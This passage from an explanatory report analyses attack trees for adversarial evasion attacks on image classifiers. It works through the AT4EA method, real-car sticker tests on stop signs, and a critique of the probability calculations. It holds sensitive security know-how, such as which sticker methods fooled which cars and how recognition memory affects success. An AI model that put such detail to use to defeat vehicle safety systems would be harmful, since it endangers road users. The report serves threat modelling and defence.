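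A per-image worst-case evaluation measures the overlap directly. The researcher records which methods succeeded on each image, not just each method's error rate, and then counts the images on which at least one succeeded. For example, if FGSM succeeds on images 1 to 6 out of ten and SimBA succeeds on images 1 to 5 and 7, each has an error rate of 60% and the worst-case rate is 70%. The evaluation needs no additional experiments, and it can save computing time because the second method only has to run on the images where the first failed.

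Whether 60% or 70% is the right value for the OR node depends on the attacker. An attacker with a copy of the model can try both methods in private and use whichever works, so they achieve the worst-case rate of 70% without added risk. An attacker who has one attempt and cannot test anything first must choose one method, so the maximum, 60%, is correct. An attacker with a proxy model falls in between, because success on the proxy makes success on the target more likely but does not guarantee it.

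### One-off effort and repeated use

In Schneier's example, a $20,000 bribe opens one safe, and opening another requires another bribe. With adversarial examples, most of the work goes into the first one, when the attacker has to obtain a model, get the attack program to run and find out what survives printing. After that, the program can compute a sticker pattern for another sign with very little additional effort.

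Suppose the program costs $12,000 to develop, each set of stickers costs $30, and removing a sign costs $50 in labour (these figures are invented). For one sign, the sticker attack costs $12,030 and removal costs $50. For n signs, the costs are $12,000 + $30n and $50n, so stickers are cheaper above 600 signs. Which branch gives the minimum at the OR node therefore depends on the number of signs, which does not appear in the tree. The comparison also changes if someone else has already published the program, because the next attacker saves most of the $12,000.

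The idea that the one-off part dominates has some support from practice. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) quotes Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos. In his view, the optimisation behind an adversarial example is less expensive than engineering a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving an obvious signature for defenders to look for.

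Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to alter ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams managed all seventy evasions, and the organisers ranked them by number of queries. The winners used 320 and the third-placed contestant 608, so by that measure the winning attack took about half as much effort. But the winners were two scientists from the security company Kaspersky who finished on day 42, while the third-placed contestant worked alone and finished on day 12. The winners had deliberately waited to see how others were doing, so 42 days overstates their work, but their low query count still owed a lot to expert knowledge of how web pages work. The fourth team automated its 9,982 queries and probably spent little human effort.

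Research papers rarely count that effort. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences, and 27% of them did not mention economics. According to the slides for their 2023 conference talk, they found only three papers that gave a cost in dollars, and none that included human labour.

Computing time is easier to measure. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Meyers (2025) found through large experiments that attackers can often generate adversarial examples in linear time, meaning the work grows only in proportion to the size of the problem. Meyers concludes that attackers have a computational advantage over defenders. According to Raff and colleagues, training a robust model can easily take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as training an ordinary one. Meyers also proposes a metric for predicting when a model will fail under attack, so that developers can reject weak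 designs early, and extends it to real-world costs.

The error rate in an attack tree depends on how much computation the attacker uses as well as on the perturbation limit. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes a method that uses the gradient to find promising changes to a file, tries several at each step and keeps the best. Trying more candidates raised the success rate at first, but beyond a certain point it made little difference. If an analyst takes the error rate from an experiment that used a lot of computation and the cost from one that used little, nobody can achieve that rate at that cost.

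### From the laboratory to the road

The error rates discussed so far come from models tested in a laboratory. In a study presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2025, Wang and colleagues tested whether similar rates occur in cars that people can buy. They borrowed or rented four models from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from the fifteen best-selling brands in the United States. One car recognises only stop signs, two recognise only speed limit signs, and one recognises both.

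Wang and colleagues tested stickers meant to hide a sign from a car. They computed the stickers with RP2 and two later methods, SIB and FTE, using each method on two publicly available proxy models. They tried each of the thirty combinations of car, sign, method and proxy model three times on the roof of a parking structure, on sunny afternoons and at 5 miles per hour. The cars recognised every unaltered sign.

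Twenty-eight of the thirty combinations failed all three times. The other two, both against the stop sign in the same car, worked all three times. The overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, while the rates for transfer to unknown models in the original papers averaged 51.6%. An analyst who had relied on those papers would also have ranked the methods wrongly, since FTE never worked despite having the highest published transfer rate (89.8%), while RP2, which had the lowest (18.9%), produced one of the two successes.

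However, the 6.67% average is a poor guide to an attacker's chances if they know which car they are facing. Two of the six attacks worked reliably for the stop sign in the one vulnerable car, and no attack worked reliably in any other case.

Wang and colleagues think that part of the explanation is memory. Three of the four cars stored a sign once they had recognised it and kept it until they had driven past, even if the sign had been out of sight for a minute. One second of visibility was enough. To hide a sign from such a car, the stickers have to work at every moment of the approach. To make the car see a sign that isn't there, a fake only has to work once. If the attack succeeds with probability fⱼ at moment j, the two cases are:

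Hiding a sign = ∏ fⱼ

Making a sign appear = 1 − ∏(1 − fⱼ)

These are the usual formulas for AND and OR nodes. With five moments and a probability of 0.5 at each, hiding a sign succeeds 3% of the time and making one appear succeeds 97% of the time. A laboratory test that averages over camera frames would give 50% for both.

Wang and colleagues applied a version of the first formula to white-box attacks on laboratory models, averaging over several driving speeds and memory times:

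| Method | Average over camera frames | Whole approach, with memory |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

RP2 does so badly because it worked in only 10% of frames at 5 to 10 metres, though it worked in all frames at 25 to 30 metres. For stickers transferred to the six other models, the average fell from 39.1% to 12.6%. These figures may be slightly too low because multiplying the probabilities treats successive moments as independent, but stickers that work at one moment are probably more likely to work at the next.

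Memory cannot fully explain the results. The one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop sign, while both successes were against a car that had it. The study's limits also call for some caution. Three failures in a row are weak evidence about any one combination, because an attack that works a third of the time would fail three times running in about 30% of cases. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild the three methods, as none of the code was public. They tested hiding a sign, whereas the root of Yamaguchi and Aoki's tree is getting the car to mistake a sign for a different one. Wang and colleagues expect memory to affect misclassification differently, depending on whether the car lets a later reading replace an earlier one.

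*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports an earlier result that was more favourable to the attacker. It claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system, and reports that its altered signs fooled the system consistently in real driving conditions. This is compatible with the findings of Wang and colleagues, who also found attacks that worked every time, but it shows that an analyst can infer little about one car from a single success or failure on another.

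In other systems, the input may never reach the model that the researcher attacked. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook filters spam in four layers. The first looks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for unusual behaviour. The fourth is a deep-learning model that judges the content. A spammer has to get past all four and, if blocked, usually cannot tell which layer was responsible. If the chance of passing each of the first three layers were 30%, and the model misclassified 90% of the spam that reached it, the overall chance of getting through would be about 2.4%.

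### Whether attackers use these methods at all

Apruzzese and colleagues' title also summarizes their position in a wider argument. They searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures, and got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". They also carried out the study of phishing pages that Vassilev and colleagues describe. Of the 100 pages they selected, 25 altered the style of the company's name, 23 blurred the logo and 20 cropped it, all of which people can do by hand.

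The evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive. Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they cannot be certain how a given page was made, and on their slides they answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". They also looked only at pages on which the detector was unsure, so their sample would have excluded any page that made the detector confidently wrong, and a good optimisation method might produce such pages.

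Two papers make similar claims about network intrusion detectors. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that the attacks are impractical, particularly against models that change over time. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) adds that outsiders cannot see a detector's gradients or easily query it, and that simple changes made blindly are more practical. These are sensible arguments about difficulty, but the papers are not independent evidence on whether real attackers use gradients, because both rely on work by Apruzzese and co-authors for that point.

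Part of the dispute is about terminology. A blurred logo that fools a detector is an adversarial example in the usual sense. Optimisation seems to be rare, and whether an attacker uses it may not matter much to the defender. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* points out that an attacker could follow much the same procedure without a gradient, by trying random changes and keeping the best.

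Raff and colleagues explain why attackers might not use adversarial examples. Someone who broke into a hospital could change a patient's diagnosis by altering a scan with a white-box attack, but the same access would let them edit the medical record directly. Malware authors can get past antivirus programs with standard tools that scramble a file's contents. Raff and colleagues still rate black-box and gray-box evasion as realistic. In one of their cases, researchers reverse-engineered an antivirus product by Cylance and found pieces of text that its detector treated as a sign of harmless software. Adding this text to malicious files made the detector pass them. Anyone could buy and examine the product, and Raff and colleagues consider a more robust model one of the few workable defences.

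Whether a defence is worth using also depends on how often attacks occur. In a simplified model by Raff and colleagues, an ordinary classifier has accuracy A, a share p of its inputs are attacks, and every attack succeeds. If all errors cost the same and training costs nothing extra, a robust classifier is worthwhile only if it loses less than A × p in accuracy. With 95% accuracy and 1% attacks, the robust classifier's accuracy must stay above 94.05%. But the result is very sensitive to the assumption about error costs. If an error caused by an attacker costs 100 times as much as an ordinary one, a robust classifier would be worthwhile even if it lost almost 48 percentage points of accuracy.

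Attack trees are still useful despite these problems. If crude methods are cheaper than gradient-based attacks, a tree that includes both will show it. Apruzzese and colleagues want researchers to base threat models on what attacks and defences cost, and Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, criticise research that studies models in isolation from the systems around them. A tree can also show how a defence changes which attack is cheapest. If the manufacturer's map of stop sign positions defeats the bag over the sign, adversarial stickers may become the cheapest remaining attack, but the analyst can only see this if the tree already includes them.

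### What a conventional tree can absorb

Conventional trees seem able to handle most of the characteristics of evasion attacks, although Yamaguchi and Aoki write that they cannot. The usual rules for probability accept any number between 0 and 1, so a leaf can hold a measured error rate if its label is specific enough to test. For example, a researcher can test "RP2 stickers make this classifier miss the sign throughout the approach", but "RP2 stickers work" is too vague. If the analyst also wants to know how likely the attack is to happen, the attempt needs its own leaf under the same AND node.

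The analyst can deal with overlap by merging the methods into one leaf, "at least one of the tested methods works", and giving it the worst-case error rate, but the tree then no longer shows which method is the most dangerous. Implementation difficulty fits the existing attributes for cost or skill, and queries add up across steps as dollars do.

One-off effort takes more care to model because the analyst has to fix the number of targets in advance and add a separate leaf for developing the program. If several branches use the same program, they share that leaf, and the plain bottom-up algorithm may count the effort twice.

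The more general scheme can include even the perturbation limit, because a leaf can hold a set of trade-offs instead of a single number. For the simple classifier above, the set would be the four pairs of limit and error rate in the table. The same tree could then give different values for an attacker who must keep the change invisible and one who needn't.

Better leaves do not make up for missing data. However the tree is arranged, it cannot account for a method that nobody has published yet, show how a car's software will respond to stickers that nobody has tried on it, or show how often anyone attempts an attack. The comparison between stickers and a bag over the sign depends heavily on that frequency.

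## An attack tree with separate nodes for machine-learning methods

In an evasion attack, the attacker must generate an adversarial example and then get it to the model. In the plain tree for the stop sign, "compute a sticker pattern" and "place the stickers" are leaves of the same kind, although their values come from different sources. AT4EA, the extension by Yamaguchi and Aoki, has separate nodes for generating the example and for delivering it. For each attack, the tree separates the machine-learning methods from the conventional steps, and the nodes above the attacks group them by the kind of method they use.

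### The seven node types

From the top of the tree to the bottom, with Yamaguchi and Aoki's abbreviations, the types are:

1. The root holds the attacker's objective, such as fooling a car's recognition of stop signs. It succeeds when any of its children succeeds.
2. A method attribute node (AEA) holds one property of adversarial example methods, such as "physical" or "one-step". Only methods with that property may appear below it. It also succeeds when any child succeeds.
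3. A scenario node holds one way of carrying out the attack, such as putting stickers on the sign. It always has two children, a list of methods and a list of conventional steps, and it succeeds only when both do.
4. A list of methods (AEML) groups the adversarial example methods that an attacker could use in the scenario. It succeeds when at least one of them fools the classifier.
5. A method node (AEM) is a leaf for one adversarial example method, such as RP2. It holds an error rate, a frequency value and a number of queries, and succeeds if the method's adversarial example fools the target model.
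6. A list of conventional steps (CAL) groups everything else the attacker has to do. It succeeds when the attacker has completed every step.
7. A conventional step (CA) holds a probability and a number of queries, and succeeds when the attacker completes it. The analyst can leave it as a leaf or put an ordinary attack tree under it.

These node types follow ordinary OR and AND logic. The root, the attribute nodes and the lists of methods are OR nodes, while the scenarios and the lists of conventional steps are AND nodes. Fixing the rule for each type is still useful because a reader who knows a node's type also knows whether the attacker needs one child or all of them. Shostack's complaint about unmarked ANDs and ORs then applies only to the ordinary trees under the conventional steps.

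The attribute nodes, such as "physical", differ from the nodes in Schneier's trees, which are all things the attacker does or achieves. An attribute node works more like a heading for attacks that share a property. For example, FGSM can appear under "one-step", but the Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack cannot, because it improves its result over many iterations.

The edges below the root and the attribute nodes also have weights, which represent how often attackers choose each branch. An analyst would use them to record, for example, that attackers are more likely to put stickers on a sign than to alter a live camera feed. The weights later factor into the attack probability.

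### Sorting the methods into a matrix

The analyst first collects the methods from research papers, since no public catalogue lists them, and enters each one as a row in a matrix with four columns for its attributes. Three columns record whether the method is digital or physical, whether it is one-step or iterative, and what the attacker has to know. The fourth, scope, records whether the method produces individual changes, each computed for one particular input, or universal changes, which the attacker computes once and can add to any input.

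Yamaguchi and Aoki give the row for FGSM as an example, and RP2 and SimBA fit the same scheme:

| Method | Digital or physical | Scope | Computation | Attacker's knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | digital | individual | one-step | full |
| RP2 | physical | individual | iterative | full |
| SimBA | digital | individual | iterative | queries only |

"Full" means that the method needs a model's internals. These can come from the target model or a proxy, so one row of the matrix can lead to several attacks. This is presumably why the road-sign tree in Yamaguchi and Aoki's experiments has nine method nodes although its matrix has only four methods.

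The columns correspond to four of the nine axes that *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt, 2020) uses to classify adversarial images and attacks. Yamaguchi and Aoki cite this survey for its taxonomy. Some of the other axes, such as whether the attacker interferes during or after training, do not distinguish between evasion attacks.

But dropping the distinction between targeted and untargeted attacks seems like a loss. Machado and colleagues list RP2 as targeted and FGSM as untargeted. If the attacker needs the car to read "speed limit", and FGSM mostly makes it read "no entry", then FGSM's error rate overstates how useful it is to this attacker. The matrix also has no column for what the model must return to a query. A defender could stop SimBA by hiding the confidence scores, but that wouldn't stop methods that need only the label, and the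 matrix gives those methods the same entries as SimBA.

An analyst can save time by copying attributes from a survey, but surveys contain mistakes. Machado and colleagues write that every attack in their table except FGSM and L-BFGS computes its changes iteratively, but L-BFGS is named after an iterative optimisation algorithm. An analyst who copied this entry would label L-BFGS "one-step" and might conclude that it is fast enough for a live camera feed.

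### Building the sticker branch

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) introduced RP2, and the paper's description of the attack explains most of RP2's row in the matrix. The attacker photographs a sign from different distances and angles and adds artificial variations in brightness and cropping. A first optimisation over the sign's whole surface finds the areas where the classifier is most vulnerable. A second confines the pattern to those areas, in shapes that resemble graffiti, and penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. The attacker then prints the pattern, cuts it out and sticks it on the sign. RP2 is therefore physical and iterative, and it is white-box because the optimisation needs the classifier's architecture and weights.

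The remaining entry, "individual", fits less well. *The Attack Generator* (2019), which proposes another taxonomy, uses the term for a change made for one specific input image, whereas RP2's stickers have to work in many different pictures of the sign. RP2 seems closer to that taxonomy's third scope, "contextual", which is for a fixed change that works in particular situations. "Individual" is still the better choice when only two values are available, because an attacker who designs stickers for a stop sign cannot expect them to work on anything else.

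In the second step, the analyst turns the matrix into scenarios. Yamaguchi and Aoki's key idea is that a method's attributes are related to the attacker's other tasks, because the attacker has to satisfy the method's assumptions. RP2 assumes full knowledge of the model, so the attacker has to obtain information about it. Its result is physical, so the attacker has to put stickers on the sign. With a digital method, they would have to get between the camera and the classifier instead. The finished scenario contains:

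- Attributes: physical, individual, iterative, white-box
- Conventional steps: obtain model information, place the stickers
- Available methods: RP2

The last line can also include any other method with the same four attributes. Yamaguchi and Aoki added this line because they found nothing like it in ATLAS, a public framework that describes attacks on AI systems by the attackers' tactics, techniques and procedures. ATLAS covers the procedures but not the adversarial example methods that fit them.

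Yamaguchi and Aoki are inconsistent about which methods belong in the sticker scenario. In their text, they include both RP2 and the adversarial patch, a printed image that an attacker puts in view of the camera, but their scenario table and finished branch include only RP2. The table is probably right, because attackers usually design a patch to work in any scene, which would make it universal. The choice matters because the patch is much easier to produce than RP2's stickers. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.attacks.evasion* documentation describes a ready-made program for producing it, with default settings for rotation, size and number of iterations.

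The third step is mechanical. The attacker's goal becomes the root. The four attributes become a chain of nodes below it, always in the same order, and the scenario goes at the end of the chain with its two lists. For the sticker attack, the result is:

- **Root: fool road sign recognition**
  - Attribute: physical
    - Attribute: individual
      - Attribute: iterative
        - Attribute: white-box
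          - Scenario: sticker attack (AND)
            - List of methods (OR)
              - Method: RP2
            - List of conventional steps (AND)
              - Step: obtain model information
              - Step: place the stickers

In the plain tree, training a proxy was one way to get a model for this attack, but AT4EA moves the proxy to another branch because an attacker who relies on one does not have white-box knowledge of the target. Printing has no node, though an analyst could reasonably count it as part of RP2, which already allows for printing errors, or as part of placing the stickers.

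### Merging the branches

The pattern produces one branch per scenario, and the analyst then merges the branches from the root down until their nodes differ. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, for example, describes printing whole altered signs without access to the car's model. If an attacker computed such a sign on a proxy model, the scenario would probably share the root, "physical", "individual" and "iterative" with the sticker attack. The two branches would split only at the attacker's knowledge, where the merged tree would have a "black-box (proxy)" node beside "white-box", each with its own scenario.

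Two branches that have separated stay separate, even if they have the same value for a later attribute. In Yamaguchi and Aoki's example, one digital attack is one-step and another is iterative. Both are white-box, but each has its own "white-box" node. The first three attributes have two values each and knowledge has three (white-box, proxy or queries), so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 possible chains, and "white-box" could appear in eight places.

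Yamaguchi and Aoki report that the merged road-sign tree has 68 nodes, including seven scenarios, nine method nodes and 23 conventional steps. Subtracting these, the root and the 14 lists leaves 14 attribute nodes. Without merging, the seven branches would need 28 attribute nodes and seven roots, for a total of 88, so merging removes 20 nodes. All three of Yamaguchi and Aoki's trees have a depth of seven because the pattern puts every method and conventional step seven levels below the root.

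### What the fixed layout gains

Schneier's approach relies on the analyst to think of every attack, whereas AT4EA provides a list to check against. Every method in the matrix must appear in at least one scenario, which is easy to check. The analyst still has to find the methods, but searching the literature for published algorithms is a better-defined task than imagining everything an attacker might do.

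The tree is also easy to update. If researchers publish another physical, individual, iterative, white-box method, the analyst only needs to add one leaf next to RP2. The two later sticker methods that Wang and colleagues tested on commercial cars would probably belong there. However, matching them by attributes would miss whether each one hides a sign or makes the car misread it, because the matrix has no column for that difference.

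Yamaguchi and Aoki also aim to reduce the expertise that an analyst needs. They cite a survey of industrial practitioners which found that neither machine-learning engineers nor incident responders were equipped to secure machine-learning systems against adversarial attacks. With AT4EA, a machine-learning engineer could fill in the matrix and measure the error rates, a security analyst could handle the conventional steps, and a short program could apply the pattern.

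This benefit is plausible but untested. Yamaguchi and Aoki built all three trees themselves, and they report no trial with analysts who lacked their knowledge. Writing the scenarios still takes judgement, and the resulting steps can be very coarse. "Obtain model information" might mean bribing an employee, taking apart a car's computer or spending months on reverse engineering. Yamaguchi and Aoki acknowledge that the conventional steps are generally abstract and that analysts may have to break them down with ordinary attack trees. Analysts have no matrix to check those trees against, so the trees depend on experience as much as Schneier's did.

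### What has no place in the tree

The tree covers only the methods in its matrix, and Yamaguchi and Aoki's road-sign matrix has four. Machado and colleagues already listed 33 attack algorithms in 2020. Yamaguchi and Aoki chose methods with distinct attributes, which is a sensible way to get a varied tree from a short list. But the list could easily omit a stronger method that has the same attributes as one it includes, and the calculated attack probability would then be too low.

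Attributes also do not fully determine the conventional steps. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a dotted sticker that goes on the camera and leaves the road sign untouched. This attack is physical, like a patch placed next to the sign, but the attacker has to reach the car rather than the sign. An analyst can handle such cases by writing two scenarios with the same attributes, and Yamaguchi and Aoki must have done so for their pneumonia classifier. That tree has eight scenarios and, by the same subtraction as before, ten attribute nodes, while eight different chains would need at least eleven. An analyst cannot tell from the matrix when a second scenario is necessary.

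Yamaguchi and Aoki note that many of their scenarios include getting query access to the model, and the tree repeats this step in each one. The copies don't inflate the attack probability the way shared steps can in an ordinary tree, because AT4EA weights the scenarios as alternatives instead of assuming that the attacker tries them all. But the tree cannot show that an attacker who has obtained the model for a sticker attack could switch to a digital attack without obtaining it again. The analyst also has to update every copy if a defender makes a shared step harder.

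The tree excludes attacks that don't use machine learning, because a scenario succeeds only if at least one adversarial example method fools the classifier. This leaves out putting a bag over the stop sign, as well as two other simple attacks that *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) mentions, knocking the sign over and covering it with a picture of another sign. A self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway, since they also fall over in the wind.

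Excluding the bag might be fair, because a car that sees no sign has not misread one. Excluding the picture of another sign is harder to justify, because the picture makes the car read "speed limit" where there should be a stop sign, which is what the sticker attacker wants. The simplest remedy is probably to make the AT4EA tree one branch of an ordinary attack tree, next to branches for removing and covering the sign.

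The sticker branch also has no node for the processing between the camera and the car's decision. Eykholt and colleagues cropped each picture by hand before passing it to their two classifiers. With this exact cropping, their abstract-art stickers caused the intended misreading in 100% of stationary tests on one classifier and 80% on the other. When they cropped the pictures partly at random, the average success rates fell to 70% and 60%. A real car must find the sign automatically, and it may also combine several frames or, as Wang and colleagues found, keep a sign it has already recognised in memory. The analyst can include these effects only by measuring RP2's error rate on the complete system.

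Finally, AT4EA covers only evasion. Yamaguchi and Aoki list three other kinds of adversarial attack: poisoning, model extraction (stealing the model through queries) and data extraction (obtaining information about the training data in a similar way). They leave extending AT4EA to these attacks for future work.

Attackers may well combine these kinds of attack. Eykholt and colleagues justify RP2's white-box assumption partly by arguing that an attacker could use model extraction to reverse-engineer a close approximation of the car's model. In the sticker branch, this would fall under "obtain model information", which AT4EA treats as a conventional step, although its success rate is unlikely to be found in crime reports. AT4EA also leaves white-box branches out of its query count, so any queries used for the extraction would not be counted. Poisoning can follow the misclassification. In Yamaguchi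 and Aoki's example of a classifier for shop items, the attacker causes misclassifications in order to inject poisoned data, but the tree ends with the misclassification.

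## Combining error rates with implementation difficulty

AT4EA boils a tree down to one number, the attack probability of the root. Yamaguchi and Aoki describe it as the frequency with which the evasion attack succeeds, and use it to compare defences. The calculation runs from the leaves up:

| Node | Attack probability |
|---|---|
| Method | err × freq |
| List of methods | maximum over the methods |
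| Conventional step | prob, a value the analyst supplies |
| List of conventional steps | product over the steps |
| Scenario | list of methods × list of conventional steps |
| Attribute node or root | w₁ × ap₁ + w₂ × ap₂ + …, over all children |

Here err is the method's error rate. The frequency value, freq, lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for methods that are easier to implement, so FGSM gets a higher value than RP2.

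Yamaguchi and Aoki take the maximum value in a list of methods because they assume that the attacker picks the most successful one. They multiply the values of conventional steps because the attacker has to complete all of them, and they multiply the results of the two lists because an adversarial example is useless without a way to deliver it. Above the scenarios in the tree, they use a weighted sum, with edge weights that the analyst sets from domain knowledge.

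### Three scenarios worked through

Suppose a stop-sign tree has three scenarios that differ in what the attacker knows about the classifier. To keep the example small, the scenarios are alternatives directly under the root. The error rates and step probabilities below are invented, but the weights and frequency values come from Yamaguchi and Aoki's experiments.

- In the sticker scenario, the attacker has the car's own model and runs RP2, with an error rate of 0.80 and a frequency value of 0.7. Obtaining the model succeeds with probability 0.05 and placing the stickers with probability 0.1.
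- In the proxy scenario, the attacker runs FGSM on a proxy model (0.40 and 0.9). Training a good proxy and inserting the altered image into the camera feed each succeed with probability 0.1.
- In the query scenario, the attacker runs SimBA (0.62 and 0.9). Gaining query access and inserting the image also have a probability of 0.1 each.

| Scenario | Best method | Conventional steps | Scenario value | Weight | Contribution to root |
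|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker | 0.80 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 0.005 | 0.0028 | 0.1 | 0.00028 |
| Proxy | 0.40 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.0036 | 0.3 | 0.00108 |
| Query | 0.62 × 0.9 = 0.558 | 0.01 | 0.00558 | 0.6 | 0.00335 |

The contributions add up to an attack probability of 0.00471.

The maximum matters when a list contains more than one method. If the proxy scenario also offered an experimental method with an error rate of 0.45 and a frequency value of 0.7, that method would score 0.315, below FGSM's 0.36, despite its higher error rate. With these frequency values, a library method with an error rate above 0.78 scores higher than any experimental method, even one that never fails. A manufacturer worried about a capable attacker would probably still want to know about such an experimental method.

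The conventional steps influence the result far more than the methods do. Yamaguchi and Aoki gave each conventional step a probability between 0.01 and 0.1, so each additional one divides a scenario's value by at least ten. If an analyst splits "place the stickers" into "print the stickers" and "put them on the sign" and gives each a probability of 0.1, the sticker attack looks ten times harder, even though the attack itself hasn't changed.

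Multiplying the steps' probabilities is also correct only if the steps are independent. Suppose one attacker in ten can obtain the model and one in ten can place the stickers unnoticed. If these abilities are unrelated, one attacker in a hundred has both. If the same well-organised attackers have both, the figure is one in ten, which is ten times the product. The true figure is presumably somewhere in between, but the analyst can't calculate it from the two probabilities alone.

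### What the frequency value measures

Yamaguchi and Aoki define freq as "the attack frequency", but write in the next sentence that it represents the difficulty of an attack with the method. Frequency and difficulty are different quantities. For example, putting a bag over a stop sign is very easy, but people rarely do it.

In their experiments, Yamaguchi and Aoki assign 0.9 to methods from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and 0.7 to all others, but do not explain how they chose these values. They took eleven of their thirteen programs from the toolbox and wrote the other two. The paper calls 0.9 and 0.7 the methods' attack probability, but they must be frequency values, since the attack probability also depends on the error rate.

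Interpreting freq as the chance that an attacker attempts the method doesn't fit the rest of the calculation. Under this interpretation, err × freq is the chance that the attacker tries the method and it works, if attempts and error rates are unrelated. In a list of four library methods, an attacker would have a 90% chance of attempting each one, so most attackers would try several, but taking the maximum only makes sense if they choose one. If they do choose one, the freq values in a list can add up to at most 1, and the analyst should sum err × freq over the list instead of taking the maximum. The analyst would also risk counting the same preference twice, because the weights higher up in the tree already represent how often attackers choose a route.

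Alternatively, freq could be the chance that an attacker who wants to use the method gets it to run. The product is then

P(program runs) × P(model errs, given that the program runs)

This is ordinary conditional probability, and taking the maximum also makes sense because it gives the best chance of success for an attacker who commits to one method. This interpretation also makes freq something an analyst could measure. If twenty programmers had a week with the RP2 paper and its code, and fourteen of them produced working stickers, freq would be 0.7. This seems the most useful of the possible interpretations, although the value depends on who the programmers are, so an analyst would need different values for a student and a state laboratory.

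Two difficulties remain. The first is that the maximum can understate the attacker's chance of success, because an attacker who fails to get RP2 running can try another method without alerting anyone. Suppose the list also contains a library method with an error rate of 0.50 and a frequency value of 0.9, which gives a product of 0.45. The maximum is still RP2's 0.56. But if the attacker tries RP2 first and uses the library method when RP2 doesn't run, the chance of success is 0.56 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.695, assuming that failing to get RP2 running doesn't make the library method more likely to fail.

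The other difficulty is with repeated attacks. Multiplying an error rate of 0.80 by a frequency value of 0.7 implies that an attacker with a hundred signs to alter would fool the classifier on 56 of them. That is the correct average across many attackers, but no single attacker gets a result near it. Seven in ten get the program to run and fool the classifier on about 80 signs each, while the other three fool it on none. Someone preparing for the damage one attacker could do therefore needs to plan for about 80 misclassified signs.

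Finally, freq might be only a score for ease, where 0.9 means "easy" and 0.7 means "less easy". Then err × freq is not a probability, and even the ranking of methods depends on an arbitrary choice of scores. With these scores, RP2 (0.80 × 0.7 = 0.56) ranks higher than the library method above (0.50 × 0.9 = 0.45). If "less easy" were scored 0.5 instead, RP2 would drop to 0.40 and rank lower, although both pairs of scores express the same judgement that the library method is easier.

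### Fixed weights and attackers who switch

The weighted sum is easy to justify. If 60% of attackers choose the query route, 30% the proxy and 10% the stickers, the chance that a randomly chosen attacker succeeds is the average of the three scenario values, weighted by those shares. But using this average to evaluate a defence causes problems.

If the manufacturer blocks the query route completely, its contribution falls to zero and the root drops from 0.00471 to 0.00136, so the defence appears to cut the risk by 71%. This is correct if everyone who would have used queries gives up. But for an attacker who switches to the best remaining route, the proxy, the figure falls only 35%, from 0.00558 to 0.0036. The pay rise in Schneier's safe example has the same problem.

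If a share s of the displaced attackers switch to the proxy and the rest give up, the root after the block is

0.00136 + 0.6 × s × 0.0036

The result for several values of s is below, together with two calculations that have no weights at all:

| Attackers' behaviour | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced attackers all give up (s = 0) | 0.00471 | 0.00136 | 71% |
| Half of them switch (s = 0.5) | 0.00471 | 0.00244 | 48% |
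| All of them switch (s = 1) | 0.00471 | 0.00352 | 25% |
| One attacker takes the best route | 0.00558 | 0.0036 | 35% |
| One attacker tries every route | 0.0119 | 0.0064 | 46% |

Yamaguchi and Aoki model a limit on queries by setting the blocked methods to zero. They mention no change to the weights, so their approach corresponds to the first row. However, their own choice of weights supports the third row. They use 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for white-box, proxy and query attacks, but 0.1 and 0.9 where apparently only white-box and proxy attacks are possible, which adds the full query weight of 0.6 to the proxy weight. A system that blocks all query attacks is in much the same position as one that never allowed them, so it would be consistent to use 0.1 and 0.9 after the block as well, which gives a reduction of 25%.

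How many attackers would switch depends on why they chose their route. For example, someone who can reach the inside of a car but has never seen its model cannot move to the white-box route. If the weights represent what different attackers are able to do, it is reasonable to hold them fixed when one route closes. Fixed weights are harder to justify here, because an attacker who can alter the camera image for a query attack can also alter it for a proxy attack, and can train the proxy at home. So s is probably closer to 1 than to 0.

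AT4EA does let attackers switch methods within a scenario. Suppose the query scenario contains a second method with an error rate of 0.50 and a frequency value of 0.9. If a defence stops only SimBA, the second method becomes the maximum, and the scenario's value falls by 19%, from 0.00558 to 0.0045. Now suppose that the second method is universal while SimBA is individual. The pattern then puts them in separate branches. With a weight of 0.5 each, the two branches total 0.00504 before the defence and 0.00225 after it, a reduction of 55%. The attacker has the same two methods in both cases, and the results differ only because of an entry in the matrix of attributes, which has little to do with whether an attacker would switch.

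The weighted average can also fall when attackers gain an option. If an analyst discovers a fourth route with a value of 0.001 and gives it a weight of 0.1, taken proportionally from the other three, the root's value drops from 0.00471 to 0.00434 and the system looks safer. A new route can never have this effect under either of the calculations without weights.

Yamaguchi and Aoki give no data to support the weights 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and it is hard to see where such data would come from. The choice of weights has a limited effect on the root value, because a weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest scenario values, here 0.0028 and 0.00558. It has a much larger effect on the evaluation of defences. Reversing the weights (to 0.6 for stickers, 0.3 for the proxy and 0.1 for queries) lowers the root value by about 30%, to 0.00332, but blocking the query route then reduces it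 by 17% rather than 71%.

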